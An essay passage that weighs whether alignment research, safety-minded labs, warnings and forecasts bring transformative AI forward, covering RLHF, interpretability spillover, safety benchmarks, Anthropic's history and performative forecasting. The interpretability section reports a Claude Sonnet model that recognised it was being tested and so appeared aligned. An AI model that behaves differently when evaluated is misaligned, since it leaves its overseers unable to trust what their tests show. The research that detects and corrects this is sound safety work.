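Some people do exceed their share by that much. In a footnote he later added to *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano made a wild guess that his work at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 put him among the 100 people who most accelerated AI, though not the top ten. He estimated that he contributed a few tenths of a percent of progress, or a few days in total. In the illustration, 0.3% is 300 times an average person's share, so an ordinary safety researcher who sped up capabilities that much would do net harm. Christiano would break even if he did about 0.4% of the safety field's work. There were perhaps 300 alignment researchers in 2022, and fewer before, so an average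 one did nearly that much, and he was one of the best known.

The argument assumes that the safety field achieves something. Christiano said that if alignment work wasn't really helping, he would have more important reasons than spillover to stop doing it.

### Do people who are right early count for more?

Beth Barnes, who later founded METR, replied to him in the same session. She agreed with his overall point but thought he sometimes overestimated how obvious things were to everyone else. She argued that if the safety community is broadly right about AI, it understands some important things about how AI will develop that other researchers get surprisingly wrong, so it could contribute as much as a much larger part of the field.

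Later events have supported her view. People who expected AGI early helped to found OpenAI and Anthropic, and both companies committed to scaling up models before most of the industry did. Christiano said in 2023 that the best argument against people like him was about their involvement in training language models in the first place, more than about RLHF.

In a later discussion on LessWrong, one participant accepted that Barnes had been right about the past but thought the effect had faded. The participant argued that the safety community once produced a small share of AI research but a large share of the research by people who took AGI seriously. Now that many more people take AGI seriously, a new person in the safety field has no special insight for the labs to exploit.

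Another participant disagreed, because believing in AGI no longer takes independent thought. Many researchers talk about AGI because it has become respectable, he said, but they still avoid subjects that sound strange, such as AI that improves itself. In his view, people who think for themselves about what comes next guide everyone else. He thought Anthropic had caught up with larger labs from far behind partly because its staff took strange-sounding ideas seriously.

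The counter-reply is stronger for ordinary researchers than for unusual ones. By the end of 2026, labs openly plan to automate their own research, so a new alignment researcher tells them nothing new by saying it is possible. Someone with an original idea about how to do it could still speed AI up by many times her share, so the factor of 83, though generous for an ordinary researcher, is a poor guide to her effect.

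### Interpretability

Interpretability research, which tries to work out what goes on inside neural networks, may speed AI up even though understanding a model doesn't in itself make it more useful. In 2022 Anthropic researchers described induction heads, small mechanisms that let a model notice a pattern earlier in a text and continue it. That December another team published H3, a design that drew on this work and was meant to handle longer texts than a transformer can. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* presents H3 as a real example of a danger that had until then been mostly theoretical.

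*Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* describes two ways that such research could speed up AI. Making a network easier to understand might directly make it more capable, though its authors knew of no case where this had happened. A finding might also inspire people who work on capabilities, and two recent papers had cited induction heads as inspiration. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts of Stanford says one could make a very long list of improvements that came from interpretability. Safety researchers fear such improvements, but Potts counts them in the field's favour because he is defending it against the charge that it is useless.

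It is less certain that such improvements last. One researcher objected in 2023 that none of them had been used in the best models or still helped at larger scale. Since then Nvidia has released models that combine transformer layers with Mamba, a later design by an H3 author and a colleague, although it is hard to tell how much Mamba owes to induction heads. A single lasting improvement could speed AI up more than all the others combined, and the same researcher pointed out that because so few last, a long run of harmless publications is weak evidence that the next one will be harmless.

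The benefits have become easier to see. In a talk called *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind describes Anthropic's tests of a Claude Sonnet model that seemed to show no misalignment because it had recognised that it was being tested. The testers compared its internal activity on prompts about tests with its activity on prompts about real users, subtracted the difference, and could then test it properly. This made a safety check more reliable, and it is hard to see how anyone would use it to build a stronger model.

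### Do safety scores rise with capability?

The more safety and capability overlap, the more progress on one is also progress on the other. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) measured this overlap. It combined each of 26 chat models' scores on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score, then checked whether models with higher capability scores also did better on well-known safety tests.

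Two tests used to measure alignment with human preferences correlated closely with capability, at 79% for MT-Bench and 62% for Chatbot Arena. For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, and Ren and colleagues counted anything below 40% as low. People prefer clever answers, so a developer can score better on these alignment tests just by training a bigger model.

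Tests of harmful behaviour give a different result. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily models do dangerous things when they have the chance, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between capability and safety. It measured capability by Chatbot Arena ratings, which Ren and colleagues had classed as a measure of alignment. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) compared models from the same company and found correlations that varied in sign, averaging −0.14 for misalignment and +0.26 for resistance to users' attempts to bypass safeguards.

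Work on making models pleasant and helpful overlaps heavily with capabilities, while work on stopping harmful behaviour seems to overlap much less. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a fund that would use measurements of this overlap, paying only for safety projects whose correlation with capabilities stays below a threshold. The threshold would tighten the further safety fell behind.

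The rule has two weaknesses. First, these correlations show that more capable models tend to score better on some safety tests, but not that working on those tests makes models more capable. A better check would apply one safety method to one model and measure its safety and capability scores before and after. Second, even that check could miss what worried Habryka about RLHF. A method can turn a model into a product that millions of people will pay for without changing its scores for knowledge and reasoning.

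### When AI does the research

Alignment researchers increasingly want AI systems to do alignment research, and a system that can run safety experiments can usually run other AI experiments too. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) predicts that automation will speed up both safety research and other AI research, but perhaps not equally, because progress in safety is harder to measure. An AI agent can keep trying until a model's test score rises, but it is much harder to design a score that rises only when the model becomes more trustworthy.

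Automation also weakens the argument from shares. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models a developer that gives 50% of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. If research is automated and we measure each field by its computing power, the safety field is a tenth the size of the capabilities field, rather than a hundredth as in the earlier illustration. Someone who directs a thousandth of the safety computing power then directs an amount equal to a ten-thousandth of the capabilities computing power. With the other numbers unchanged, her margin falls from 83 to about 8.

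Safety research can also slow AI down, because it uses computing power that could have gone to capability research. If the developer in the model raised safety's share of its computing power from 5% to 10% by taking from capability research, capability research would lose a tenth of its computing power. The developer would then fall about five weeks behind over a year, if progress were proportional to computing power. If it instead took the extra 5% from the computing power that serves customers, capability research would continue at full speed.

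Which source of computing power is better depends on how much a delay is worth and on what the customers lose. A developer that wants to limit spillover can at least take its safety team's computing power from the capability budget. This would delay the arrival of transformative AI by less than five weeks, because the developer's rivals would carry on.

### Keeping results secret

An obvious remedy is to do the research but not publish it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation, has long kept some of its ideas secret. Anthropic has said that it treats no area of research as automatically safe to publish and decides case by case what to release.

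One alignment researcher proposed that anyone with a promising idea that people will have to discover anyway to build AGI should keep it private, go on thinking about it, and discuss it openly only after someone else has published it. The world then loses little, since others would have found the idea anyway, and the researcher hasn't sped up its discovery. He admitted that he found these decisions stressful and would never know whether he was making them correctly.

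Secrecy slows safety research, because other safety researchers can't build on what they haven't read. Researchers who withhold some of their results may also leave out the piece that makes the rest useful. Those who don't publish find it harder to build a reputation, and if the people who worry about AI hold back most, the leading names in the field will be people who don't worry about it. In the earlier illustration, a paper that makes the rest of the safety field 0.1% more productive for a year adds 0.001 points. Publishing that paper is worthwhile unless doing so brings AI forward by more than about seven hours.

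Secrecy works best when someone knows exactly what the danger is. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that very pure graphite would work in a nuclear reactor. German physicists tested impure graphite, decided graphite wouldn't work, and turned to heavy water, which was scarce. If Szilard had asked physicists to publish less because physics might lead to a bomb, he would probably have achieved nothing. Most alignment papers are closer to that hypothetical case, because nobody can name the specific capability they would lead to.

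Secrecy probably would not have worked for RLHF. Christiano called it unrealistic to hope that nobody would use the method because they hadn't thought of it. He compared trying to slow AI by keeping it unhelpful to lobbying against a simpler tax code so that people will resent taxes more. He also expected this approach to create an overhang, because people would underestimate AI for longer and then increase investment more abruptly. He would much rather the training runs that produce transformative AI cost $10 billion than $1 billion, since developers who are already spending heavily have less room to speed up.

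OpenAI's own employees developed RLHF, so it did not need a published paper to learn about the method. If a researcher at a frontier lab doesn't publish a discovery, other companies are kept from it, but the researcher's own lab, the company most likely to use it, still has it.

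## Does joining or funding a safety-minded lab bring the date forward?

An alignment researcher at a frontier lab gives her employer whatever she discovers, so her choice of employer matters. Many people in the safety community have joined or invested in Anthropic because its founders share their fears about AI. Others think this has only strengthened one of the fastest competitors in the race to build it.

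### What a careful lab is supposed to achieve

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, set out the theory in *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)* (2023). He disclosed that his wife is Anthropic's president and owns shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He imagined a lab that is at least moderately competitive but much more worried about alignment than its rivals. Such a lab could make a lot of money and spend some of it on alignment research, work out good security and governance practices for other labs to copy, and train people who share its worries and later gain influence elsewhere. If it got several months ahead, it could use its AI systems to do huge amounts of safety research before anyone caught up.

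Karnofsky thought a safety-minded lab could avoid speeding AI up much if it never released anything more advanced than other labs had already released. He expected it to make big profits anyway.

Each part of the theory depends on different assumptions. Research at the frontier is justified only if researchers can learn things from the best models that they can't learn from weaker ones, and if the lab shares what it learns. For example, Anthropic needed access to Claude Sonnet's internal activity to correct for the model's awareness of being tested. But one reader of Anthropic's published safety plan complained that it assumes the company must stay at the frontier without explaining why.

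A safety-minded lab can influence its rivals only if they are willing to copy it. In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised stronger safeguards as its models became more dangerous, and OpenAI and DeepMind soon published policies of their own. But these policies are voluntary, and a company can rewrite its own. In the first version of its policy, Anthropic promised to define its fourth level of safeguards before any model reached the third. In May 2025 it released a model at the third level without having publicly defined the fourth, and a spokesperson said that the 2023 version was outdated.

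A lab that wants to improve the law has to support laws that restrict it. Anthropic's record on this is mixed. In 2024 it declined to support SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic harms from the largest models, unless legislators removed the state's power to penalise companies before any harm occurred. After legislators amended the bill, Amodei wrote to the governor in cautious support. The bill's backers welcomed the letter, but the governor vetoed the bill. In 2025 Amodei opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, but asked that such laws stay narrowly focused on transparency. The legal waiting period he now proposes is far more demanding than anything Anthropic supported then.

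The last requirement, and the hardest to check in advance, is that the lab's leaders would stop if they had to. Karnofsky pointed out that until AI is actually dangerous, leaders can always argue that they must move fast now to stay relevant and do good later. He called helping AI labs the trickiest option on his list, with the largest possible downside, but thought it could well be good in many cases.

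### Did Anthropic's founders start the race they now want to slow?

In September 2025 a critic from the safety community argued that Anthropic's leading researchers had acted as moderate accelerationists from the beginning. The critic's argument starts at OpenAI, where Amodei co-led the team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3. He had a safety reason for building larger models. He wanted to use human feedback on a language model good enough to discuss people's values with them.

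His teams also found scaling laws, regular relationships between a model's performance and its size, training data and the computing power used to train it. According to the journalist Karen Hao, who wrote a history of OpenAI, Amodei came to see larger language models as perhaps the fastest path to AGI. He argued that OpenAI should scale up as fast as possible but delay releasing the results, so that it would have time to make them safe before less careful companies caught up. For GPT-3 he wanted to use all ten thousand chips in a new Microsoft supercomputer at once, at a time when researchers considered a few dozen chips large-scale. Some of his colleagues wanted to scale up more gradually.

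The critic mainly complains that OpenAI then gave away its lead. In January 2020 it published the scaling laws in a paper whose authors included four future co-founders of Anthropic. It described GPT-3 in another paper and began selling access to the model in June 2020, apparently sooner than Amodei had wanted. DeepMind responded by putting more resources into language models. Researchers at Google and Meta asked their managers to do the same, mostly without success until ChatGPT came out. The critic guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years, and that Amodei's group removed most of the obstacles.

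The critic's complaint about Anthropic itself is that its actions contradicted its stated aims. In March 2023 Anthropic wrote that it did not wish to advance the rate of capabilities progress, and that it had kept its first Claude model for safety research since spring 2022 instead of releasing it. A month later, journalists obtained its pitch to investors, which described a model ten times as capable as the best then available. Claude could soon read about 75,000 words at once, roughly three times ChatGPT's limit, and in October 2024 Anthropic was the first to release an agent that operates a computer's browser. The critic conceded that none of these was a major advance, and that Anthropic had released models less recklessly than OpenAI.

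The argument is strongest for 2019 and 2020, when few other companies were ready to spend so much on scale. Even then, it depends on giving one group a lot of the credit, though Sutskever also wanted to scale up and officially directed the work, and Altman was pushing for the biggest possible bet. An employee who joined Anthropic in 2021 replied that many of the critic's claims were wrong and that Hao was not a reliable source on the company, but didn't go into detail.

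### Was it better to have GPT-3 early?

Another reader agreed that GPT-3 had sped up AI with no direct safety benefit, but still thought that the sooner it came out, the better. This reader argued that if OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind had never existed, someone would have scaled up language models later on much faster chips. Progress would then have been more sudden, and none of the leading companies would have cared about the risk.

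This is the overhang argument applied to a real event. Christiano, who worked at OpenAI at the time, thinks in hindsight that the effect was real, and guesses that it outweighs all the extra direct work the safety community would have done if AI progress had been slower five years earlier.

The critic replied that GPT-3 and its successors also made Nvidia and its suppliers invest more in chips, so a company that uses up spare hardware creates demand for more. The reader accepted this but still expected earlier language models to mean a slower takeoff. Neither could calculate which effect was larger. The defence probably works better for GPT-3 than for anything a lab does now, because AI companies had much less influence on chip production in 2020.

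They also disagreed about what alignment research needs. The reader thought people can align an AI only by working with that kind of AI, so time spent with nearly dangerous systems matters far more than extra years beforehand. Someone who expects progress from theory would value the extra years more. The critic thought neither approach would work, so he or she saw nothing in the labs' research that could make up for the lost time.

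The same reader also argued that when worried people refuse to work on capabilities, the main effect is to leave the work to researchers who worry less, and any slowdown is a smaller side effect. *I Would Have Solved Alignment*, an essay with a similar complaint, describes a community so afraid of speeding AI up that people hesitate even to publish alignment work. The reader's argument is a good one if worried employees change what their company does, but if they just do the same work as their colleagues, the company gains their skills and nobody is safer.

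### The estimate of three to five months

The best-known figure for Anthropic's own effect comes from a comment on Karnofsky's 2023 essay. The commenter guessed that over about nine months, Anthropic's existence had brought transformative AI forward by three to five months. The reasoning went like this:

1. Very few companies were near the frontier in mid-2023. Google had not been a serious competitor for months, so OpenAI's only close rival was Anthropic.
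2. Without that rival, OpenAI would have released ChatGPT and GPT-4 later, and would then have felt less pressure to add features to them.
3. Each new feature pushes competitors to respond, which speeds up the whole field.
4. Earlier products also bring earlier investment, chip orders and recruits, so the final speed-up could be larger than the change in release dates.

Karnofsky disagreed, mainly with the claim that releasing products sooner brings transformative AI sooner. He argued that releasing ChatGPT a few months later would not have stopped the research behind it. The companies already at the frontier had enough money to go at nearly full speed until GPT-4 appeared, and GPT-4 would have been just as impressive whenever people first saw it. He also didn't see how the effect could compound if investment and recruitment would have come anyway. A quieter launch would have delayed policymakers'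 attention as well as investors'.

He admitted that he had been more negative about careful labs in mid-2022 because he worried about this kind of acceleration. Once ChatGPT was out, he thought one more competitor would add much less to it.

Karnofsky has a family interest in the answer, but his main objection is right. Earlier estimates of the whole effect of ChatGPT's release ranged from Christiano's one to four weeks to Habryka's 8 to 16 weeks. The commenter's estimate of three to five months (13 to 22 weeks) for Anthropic's competitive pressure alone is about as large as Habryka's for ChatGPT itself. The pressure also affected GPT-4 and later features, but Anthropic was only one of the reasons OpenAI hurried. A few weeks seems more likely for that period.

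If each month of acceleration lowers the chance of a good outcome by 0.1 percentage points, even the full estimate of three to five months lowers it by 0.3 to 0.5 points. A lab that raises that chance by one point in other ways would still be worth having.

### What changes when the careful lab is in front

In 2023 Anthropic was a follower, but its recent models have advanced the frontier, so it no longer meets Karnofsky's condition of never going beyond what others have released. Its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (The Straits Times, 2026). In August its annualised revenue was more than 50% above OpenAI's, according to *OpenAI sales growth slows, unnerving investors ahead of planned IPO* (Semafor, 2026).

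A safety-minded lab's influence is more valuable when the lab leads the field. Rivals copy a company that is beating them, and officials are more likely to believe a warning from a company that knows what the best models can do and stands to lose money by giving it. A leader can also delay the arrival date by pausing, while a follower's pause has no direct effect on it.

The speed-up argument gets stronger for the same reason. Suppose Anthropic would build transformative AI three months before anyone else. Then its existence brings the arrival date forward by three months, not counting any pressure it puts on rivals. If the company stopped, it could delay the date by about three months. Its lead limits how far it can move the date in either direction on its own, so to delay AI for longer, it would have to persuade or compel the others to slow down too.

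The actual speed-up could be smaller than the lead, because Anthropic's staff and chips would otherwise be at other companies. It could also be larger, because rivals hurry to catch a leader. If Anthropic's models speed up its own research, the lead may grow. The company reported that technical staff were about four times as productive with Claude Mythos Preview, one of its models. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questions whether to take this literally, since that would mean each employee does four hours of work in one, and would call for forecasting transformative AI much sooner. Whatever the true gain, it applies to safety staff too.

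Success has also made stopping more expensive. *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed $895.4 billion to computing and infrastructure, with $70 billion due within twelve months. Four quarters like the last one would bring in $68 billion. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) adds that the company had returned to an operating loss. Such a company can afford to delay one training run, but a long pause that sent customers elsewhere could leave it unable to pay for the chips it has promised to buy.

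A trust with no financial stake in Anthropic is supposed to protect the company's mission, and in late 2024 it had the right to choose three of the five directors. But a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers, and some critics doubt that it restrains the company's leaders in practice. Listing on the stock market would add shareholders who bought their shares for the profits.

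Funders have much less influence on the date than they had in 2021. Several media outlets report that Anthropic wants to raise around $100 billion from its stock market listing, at a valuation of up to $2 trillion. A donor who buys a few million dollars' worth of shares will not noticeably speed up AI or gain any say in what the company does. The early investors may have mattered more, although Tallinn thinks the founders would have raised the money without him.

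### Safety jobs and capabilities jobs

Careers advice in the safety community has followed the labs' growth. In 2025 the advice organisation 80,000 Hours still recommended that talented engineers consider Anthropic. Most of the jobs 80,000 Hours lists have some connection to safety, but one reader noticed a few that could help only by making Anthropic more powerful, such as a job fine-tuning its models.

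Some people take capabilities jobs at safety-minded labs for the sake of safety. In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, Samin says dozens of people work on capabilities at Anthropic because they think it is good for the company to be at the frontier. He disagrees, and asks what anyone gains if Anthropic builds a system that kills everybody slightly before OpenAI does. He objects much less to alignment jobs at the company. One capabilities researcher at Anthropic believes the work reduces existential risk on balance, but sees a 25% chance that it is a horrible mistake and immensely harmful. The researcher also thinks capabilities work at other labs is probably quite bad for the world.

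A capabilities researcher mostly makes a lab do more of what it already does, so her work helps the world only if the lab does more good than harm. But a safety researcher can do good even at a harmful lab, as long as her results make its models safer by enough to outweigh the harm from any faster development.

Job titles don't always show which kind of work someone does. A team that makes a model more reliable may also be improving the product, as with RLHF.

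Safety researchers who gather in one company may start to think alike, and may be less willing to criticise an employer that pays them in shares. They also leave governments and independent testers short of people who understand frontier models.

### From Epoch to Mechanize

People can also take what they learned in the safety community to a company that openly wants AI sooner. In April 2025 Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil left Epoch AI, a research group that measures and forecasts AI progress, to found Mechanize, a startup that wants to automate all work. Mechanize builds tests, training data and simulated workplaces where AI agents can practise whole jobs by trial and error.

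Many people were angry, because Open Philanthropy had paid for much of Epoch's work and Epoch had raised money on a forum where people worried about AI risk. One of them asked whether an organisation whose views change should offer to return unspent donations. Others saw no betrayal, since Epoch had set out to understand AI, not to make it safer, and the founders of Mechanize had long openly doubted the usual arguments about risk. Jaime Sevilla, who runs Epoch and stayed there, said its staff hold a range of views. He himself favours faster AI, partly because it could matter a great deal to his older relatives whether explosive growth comes in 10 years or 20.

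How much Mechanize speeds AI up depends on whether the labs find its products useful and whether they would have built the same things themselves. If the arrival date is fixed, a donor to Epoch bought good information about AI and lost nothing when three researchers left. If the date can move, the donor also has to count against the donation any speedup those researchers cause with the expertise they gained at Epoch. That speedup could be large if Beth Barnes is right that people who understood early where AI was heading have influence far out of proportion to their number. Asking new staff about their views might reduce this risk, but a group that hired only people worried about AI would probably make worse forecasts, and others would trust those forecasts less.

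### Why Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had studied AI risk at Open Philanthropy for about seven years, joined Anthropic to help write the document that describes how Claude should behave. He explains his decision in unusual detail in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). He says that AI has a double-digit probability of destroying humanity's future, and that Anthropic itself has a serious chance of causing this or playing an important part in it. He thinks no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk, and that nobody has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely.

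He joined because he expects Anthropic to do more good than harm on average. A frontier lab can study the best models and publish what it finds, show the public when models behave alarmingly, support regulation or a pause, and use its AI systems for alignment work at the right time. He thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do these things, and that together they outweigh its contribution to the race and to the earlier arrival of transformative AI. He feels worse about today's industry when he imagines it without Anthropic.

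Carlsmith gives no figure for the speed-up. He accepts that Anthropic's researchers played a meaningful part in accelerating AI, for example through Amodei's work on the early GPT models. But he also thinks parts of the safety community have been too careful about the risk that safety work advances capabilities. He warns that his comparison could mislead, because without Anthropic its staff would be doing something else, perhaps something better. He is also wary of any argument that relies on the company doing the right thing when that would cripple it commercially. Given the spending commitments in the November 2026 filing, a long pause would now be such a case.

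His decision doesn't depend on Anthropic being good overall. He knows people who do valuable safety work inside organisations he thinks are much more likely to be harmful, and he believes they are right to be there. He also raises the objection to his own project that most of the danger from misaligned AI comes from systems that disobey their instructions, however well written.

One reader thought Carlsmith's essay made an excellent case for *not* working at Anthropic, and suggested that he campaign for an international treaty instead. Another replied that Carlsmith had simply weighed the arguments differently. Carlsmith himself says his main doubt is whether he could do more good elsewhere. The movable-date view makes that doubt more serious, because on that view a campaign for delay has a value that the fixed-date view leaves out. His own job might also do harm by bringing the date forward,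 since a model with a better character is a better product.

### How the verdict on a lab job changes

Suppose that a lab brings AI forward by four months in total, the middle of the 2023 estimate, and that a thousand capabilities researchers share the responsibility equally. Each then brings AI forward by 2.9 hours and gets a thousandth of the credit for whatever good the lab does. Suppose also that a safety researcher at the same lab adds 0.001 percentage points through her research, as in the earlier illustration, and advances capabilities a tenth as much as a capabilities researcher does. The table gives the value of each job in thousandths of a percentage point. Its last column uses the value that Bostrom's scenario implies for a month just after AGI becomes available.

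| Job | Fixed-date view | Movable-date view, month worth 0.1 points | Movable-date view, month worth 2.1 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | +1 | +0.96 | +0.16 |
| Capabilities, lab adds 1 point | +1 | +0.6 | −7.4 |
| Capabilities, lab adds 0.2 points | +0.2 | −0.2 | −8.2 |

If the date is fixed, all three jobs are worth taking. If it can move, the safety job is still worthwhile, but barely so if the time lost comes from the most valuable months. The capabilities job is worthwhile only if the lab's other benefits exceed the value of the four months lost, which is 0.4 points for early months and 8.4 for late ones.

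A careful lab could make up for an early speed-up by slowing down late. At the rates in Bostrom's scenario, Anthropic's 14-day wait would gain about one point if it added two weeks to the most productive part of the final pause, but only about 0.04 points if it added two ordinary weeks before AGI. One point is roughly twice what an early speed-up of five months loses. Amodei's proposed legal waiting period could gain more, since Lifland expects it to cause a much longer delay.

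The lab's safety team is therefore still a reasonable choice for the researcher with three offers, even if the arrival date depends on what the safety community does. She should ask whether the team can delay a release, whether it publishes its results, and how much of its work goes into the product. If the lab offered her a capabilities job instead, she would need to be confident that its leaders will slow down when doing so is expensive.

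## Do warnings, forecasts and capability tests speed AI up?

People can also affect the arrival date without building anything. Members of the safety community warn the public, forecast AI's arrival and test what models can do, mostly to make the world more careful. But warning that AI could soon end the world also implies that it could soon be extraordinarily powerful, and some listeners will want that power for themselves.

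### The hype effect

Suppose an investor and two government officials hear the same talk about the danger of superintelligence. The investor wonders which company will build it first and whether its shares are still cheap. One official wants to regulate it, while the other decides their country must get it before China does. If the investor and the second official do more to speed AI up than the first official does to slow it down, the talk has made AI arrive sooner.

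In 2022, people who worried about AI feared that warnings would speed it up, and some advised against alarming the public. The founders of DeepMind and OpenAI had drawn some of their early interest in AI from writing and talks about its dangers. Warnings raise the most suspicion when the people giving them also sell AI. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and some critics called it marketing. But that November the British government held the first international summit on AI safety, so that year's warnings did not appeal only to investors.

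Investment figures offer little support for the hype effect. Global corporate investment in AI fell by about a fifth in 2023, the year of those warnings, and the boom came two years later. Many other things affect investment, so the warnings may still have raised it above what it would otherwise have been.

Christiano argued in 2023 that better information about AI would influence governments more than investors. He said many people were already building AI as fast as they could and were short of chips, money and trained scientists, so getting a few more people excited would add less than it once had. Governments had hardly begun to act, and he thought their decisions depended more on whether experts agreed. His argument about investors has since become weaker in one respect, because they have supplied far more money than anyone was spending in 2023, which suggests that funding was not as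 close to its limit as it looked.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three experiments in which 10,800 people saw news headlines about AI. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but did not make them less worried about harms such as bias and misinformation. So warnings do raise ordinary readers' concern, at least during a survey.

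There seems to be no comparable experiment on investors, or on talented people choosing between careers in AI safety and capabilities. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble popping* asserts that optimism about AI's abilities within effective altruism, the movement much of the safety community came from, is fuelling investment, but this is a guess about how investors think. The rest of the evidence is mostly stories about individual founders and funders, and nobody collects stories about people who heard a warning and decided not to start a lab.

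### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecaster has a further problem, because publishing a predicted date may change the actual one. Herbert Simon asked in 1954 whether a pollster could publish a correct election forecast if reading it led some voters to switch to the likely winner or to the underdog. He showed that a correct forecast exists as long as voters' reactions don't jump suddenly as the forecast changes. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani reached a similar result for economic forecasts in the same year. The forecaster has to work out how people will react and publish a figure that already includes the reaction.

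In machine learning the same subject is called performative prediction, after a 2020 paper by Juan Perdomo and colleagues. They studied models whose predictions change the data they are later trained on. For example, a traffic app can fill an empty road by sending drivers down it. If people react weakly enough to each prediction, repeatedly retraining the model leads to predictions that remain accurate after people react.

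In this invented example, investors expect transformative AI in 2040, but at their current rate of spending it would arrive in 2036. If a published forecast gives a date before 2040, they spend more, and AI arrives six months sooner for each year that the forecast is earlier. The last column shows what happens if governments react instead, delaying AI by six months for each of those years.

| Published forecast | Arrival if investors react | Arrival if governments react |
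|---|---|---|
| None | 2036 | 2036 |
| 2036 | 2034 | 2038 |
| 2034 | 2033 | 2039 |
| 2032 | 2032 | 2040 |

Suppose AI would arrive in 2036 if nobody published a forecast. A forecaster works this out and publishes the date, investors read it and hurry, and AI is now due in 2034. She corrects her forecast to 2034, they hurry more, and the date moves to 2033. The process settles at 2032, where forecast and outcome agree. She looks like an excellent forecaster, but she and her readers have brought AI forward by four years.

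If governments react instead, publishing a forecast of 2036 delays AI until 2038. The forecaster then looks like an alarmist, even though the forecast was wrong because governments acted on it. A forecast of about April 2037 would have come true. If governments react abruptly, there may be no correct forecast. Suppose AI will arrive in 2033 unless officials see a forecast earlier than 2035, in which case they impose a five-year halt. A forecast of 2033 then delays AI until 2038, while a forecast of 2038 leaves the arrival date at 2033.

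How much a forecast changes the arrival date depends heavily on how strongly people react to it. If each year of earlier forecast brought AI forward by about five weeks instead of six months, the same process would settle about five months before 2036, and a single report among dozens would have an even smaller effect. Christiano estimates that a lasting 2–5% rise in investment speeds AI up by one or two weeks. If so, a forecaster would have to move an enormous amount of money to change the date by a year.

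The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so if readers caused one, that wouldn't prove the forecasts wrong. But the forecasts don't assume that nobody will invest more in AI after reading them.

### "Situational Awareness" and "AI 2027"

Two forecasts have reached far more readers than the rest. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on alignment at OpenAI, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He argued that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible, that companies would soon build computing clusters costing hundreds of billions of dollars, and that the United States had to stay ahead of China. He expected the US government to take over AGI development eventually. He worried about alignment and about spies stealing models, but much of his advice was about winning the race with China.

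He then started an investment fund of the same name, which managed more than $1.5 billion by the middle of 2025. This is the clearest case of a forecast influencing investment, although the sum is about 0.25% of that year's corporate investment in AI. When a fund buys shares from other investors, the companies receive none of that money. They benefit only if the purchases raise the share price, which makes it cheaper for them to raise money later.

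In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Aschenbrenner had predicted something close to this in his essays, and critics in the safety community have blamed him for encouraging an arms race. The timing is consistent with his having influenced the commissioners but doesn't show that he did, since rivalry with China was the commission's whole subject. The big spending plans also predate his essays. The Information had reported in March 2024 that Microsoft and OpenAI were discussing a supercomputer that might cost $100 billion.

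*AI 2027* came out in April 2025. *The "Length" of "Horizons"* reports that millions of people have read, watched or heard it, including US Vice President JD Vance. Vance discussed it with the columnist Ross Douthat that May, saying he had read it and was worried. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause as well.

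Vice President Vance was worried after reading *AI 2027*, or said he was, but he still thought about the race. *AI 2027* wasn't to blame for that, because the administration had already settled on speed before it was published. In February 2025, Vance had told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities and not about its safety.

Saffron Huang, a researcher at Anthropic, objected instead that *AI 2027* made a frightening outcome look unavoidable and hid the points at which people could act, and so made that outcome more likely. The scenario has a second ending, in which the leading company slows down and people survive, but readers who remember only the date may conclude that there is only time to compete. Even if the scenario attracted no extra investment, it could make the frightening outcome more likely by leading officials to give up on an agreement with China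 that they thought would come too late.

No published study seems to have measured how either work affected investment or policy. The effect would be hard to isolate, because new models released around the same time could also have changed investors' and officials' minds.

### Ajeya Cotra asks 47 people

Someone deciding whether to fund this work can't wait for such a study. In 2023 Ajeya Cotra, who oversaw research grants on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, wanted to fund better tests of what AI systems could do in the real world. She told colleagues she expected the tests to shorten timelines to superhuman AI, because they might reveal commercial uses and attract investment, or help researchers improve their designs. She thought the benefits outweighed this harm. If AI really was close, tests could convince people that it was, and companies and governments could tie precautions to what models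 could do.

Cotra was wary of acting alone on a question that divided her field, so she sent a survey to 47 relatively senior people who had worked full-time on AI risk for years. She tried to cover the main camps, including academics, lab staff, policy researchers and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Thirty replied. She asked whether the programme would be good or bad, leaving aside other uses of the money:

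| Answer | People |
|---|---|
| Positive | 11 |
| Lean positive | 14 |
| No idea | 4 |
| Lean negative | 1 |
| Negative | 0 |

Their first reactions had been less favourable. Only 16 of the 30 instinctively liked the idea, and 11 felt torn.

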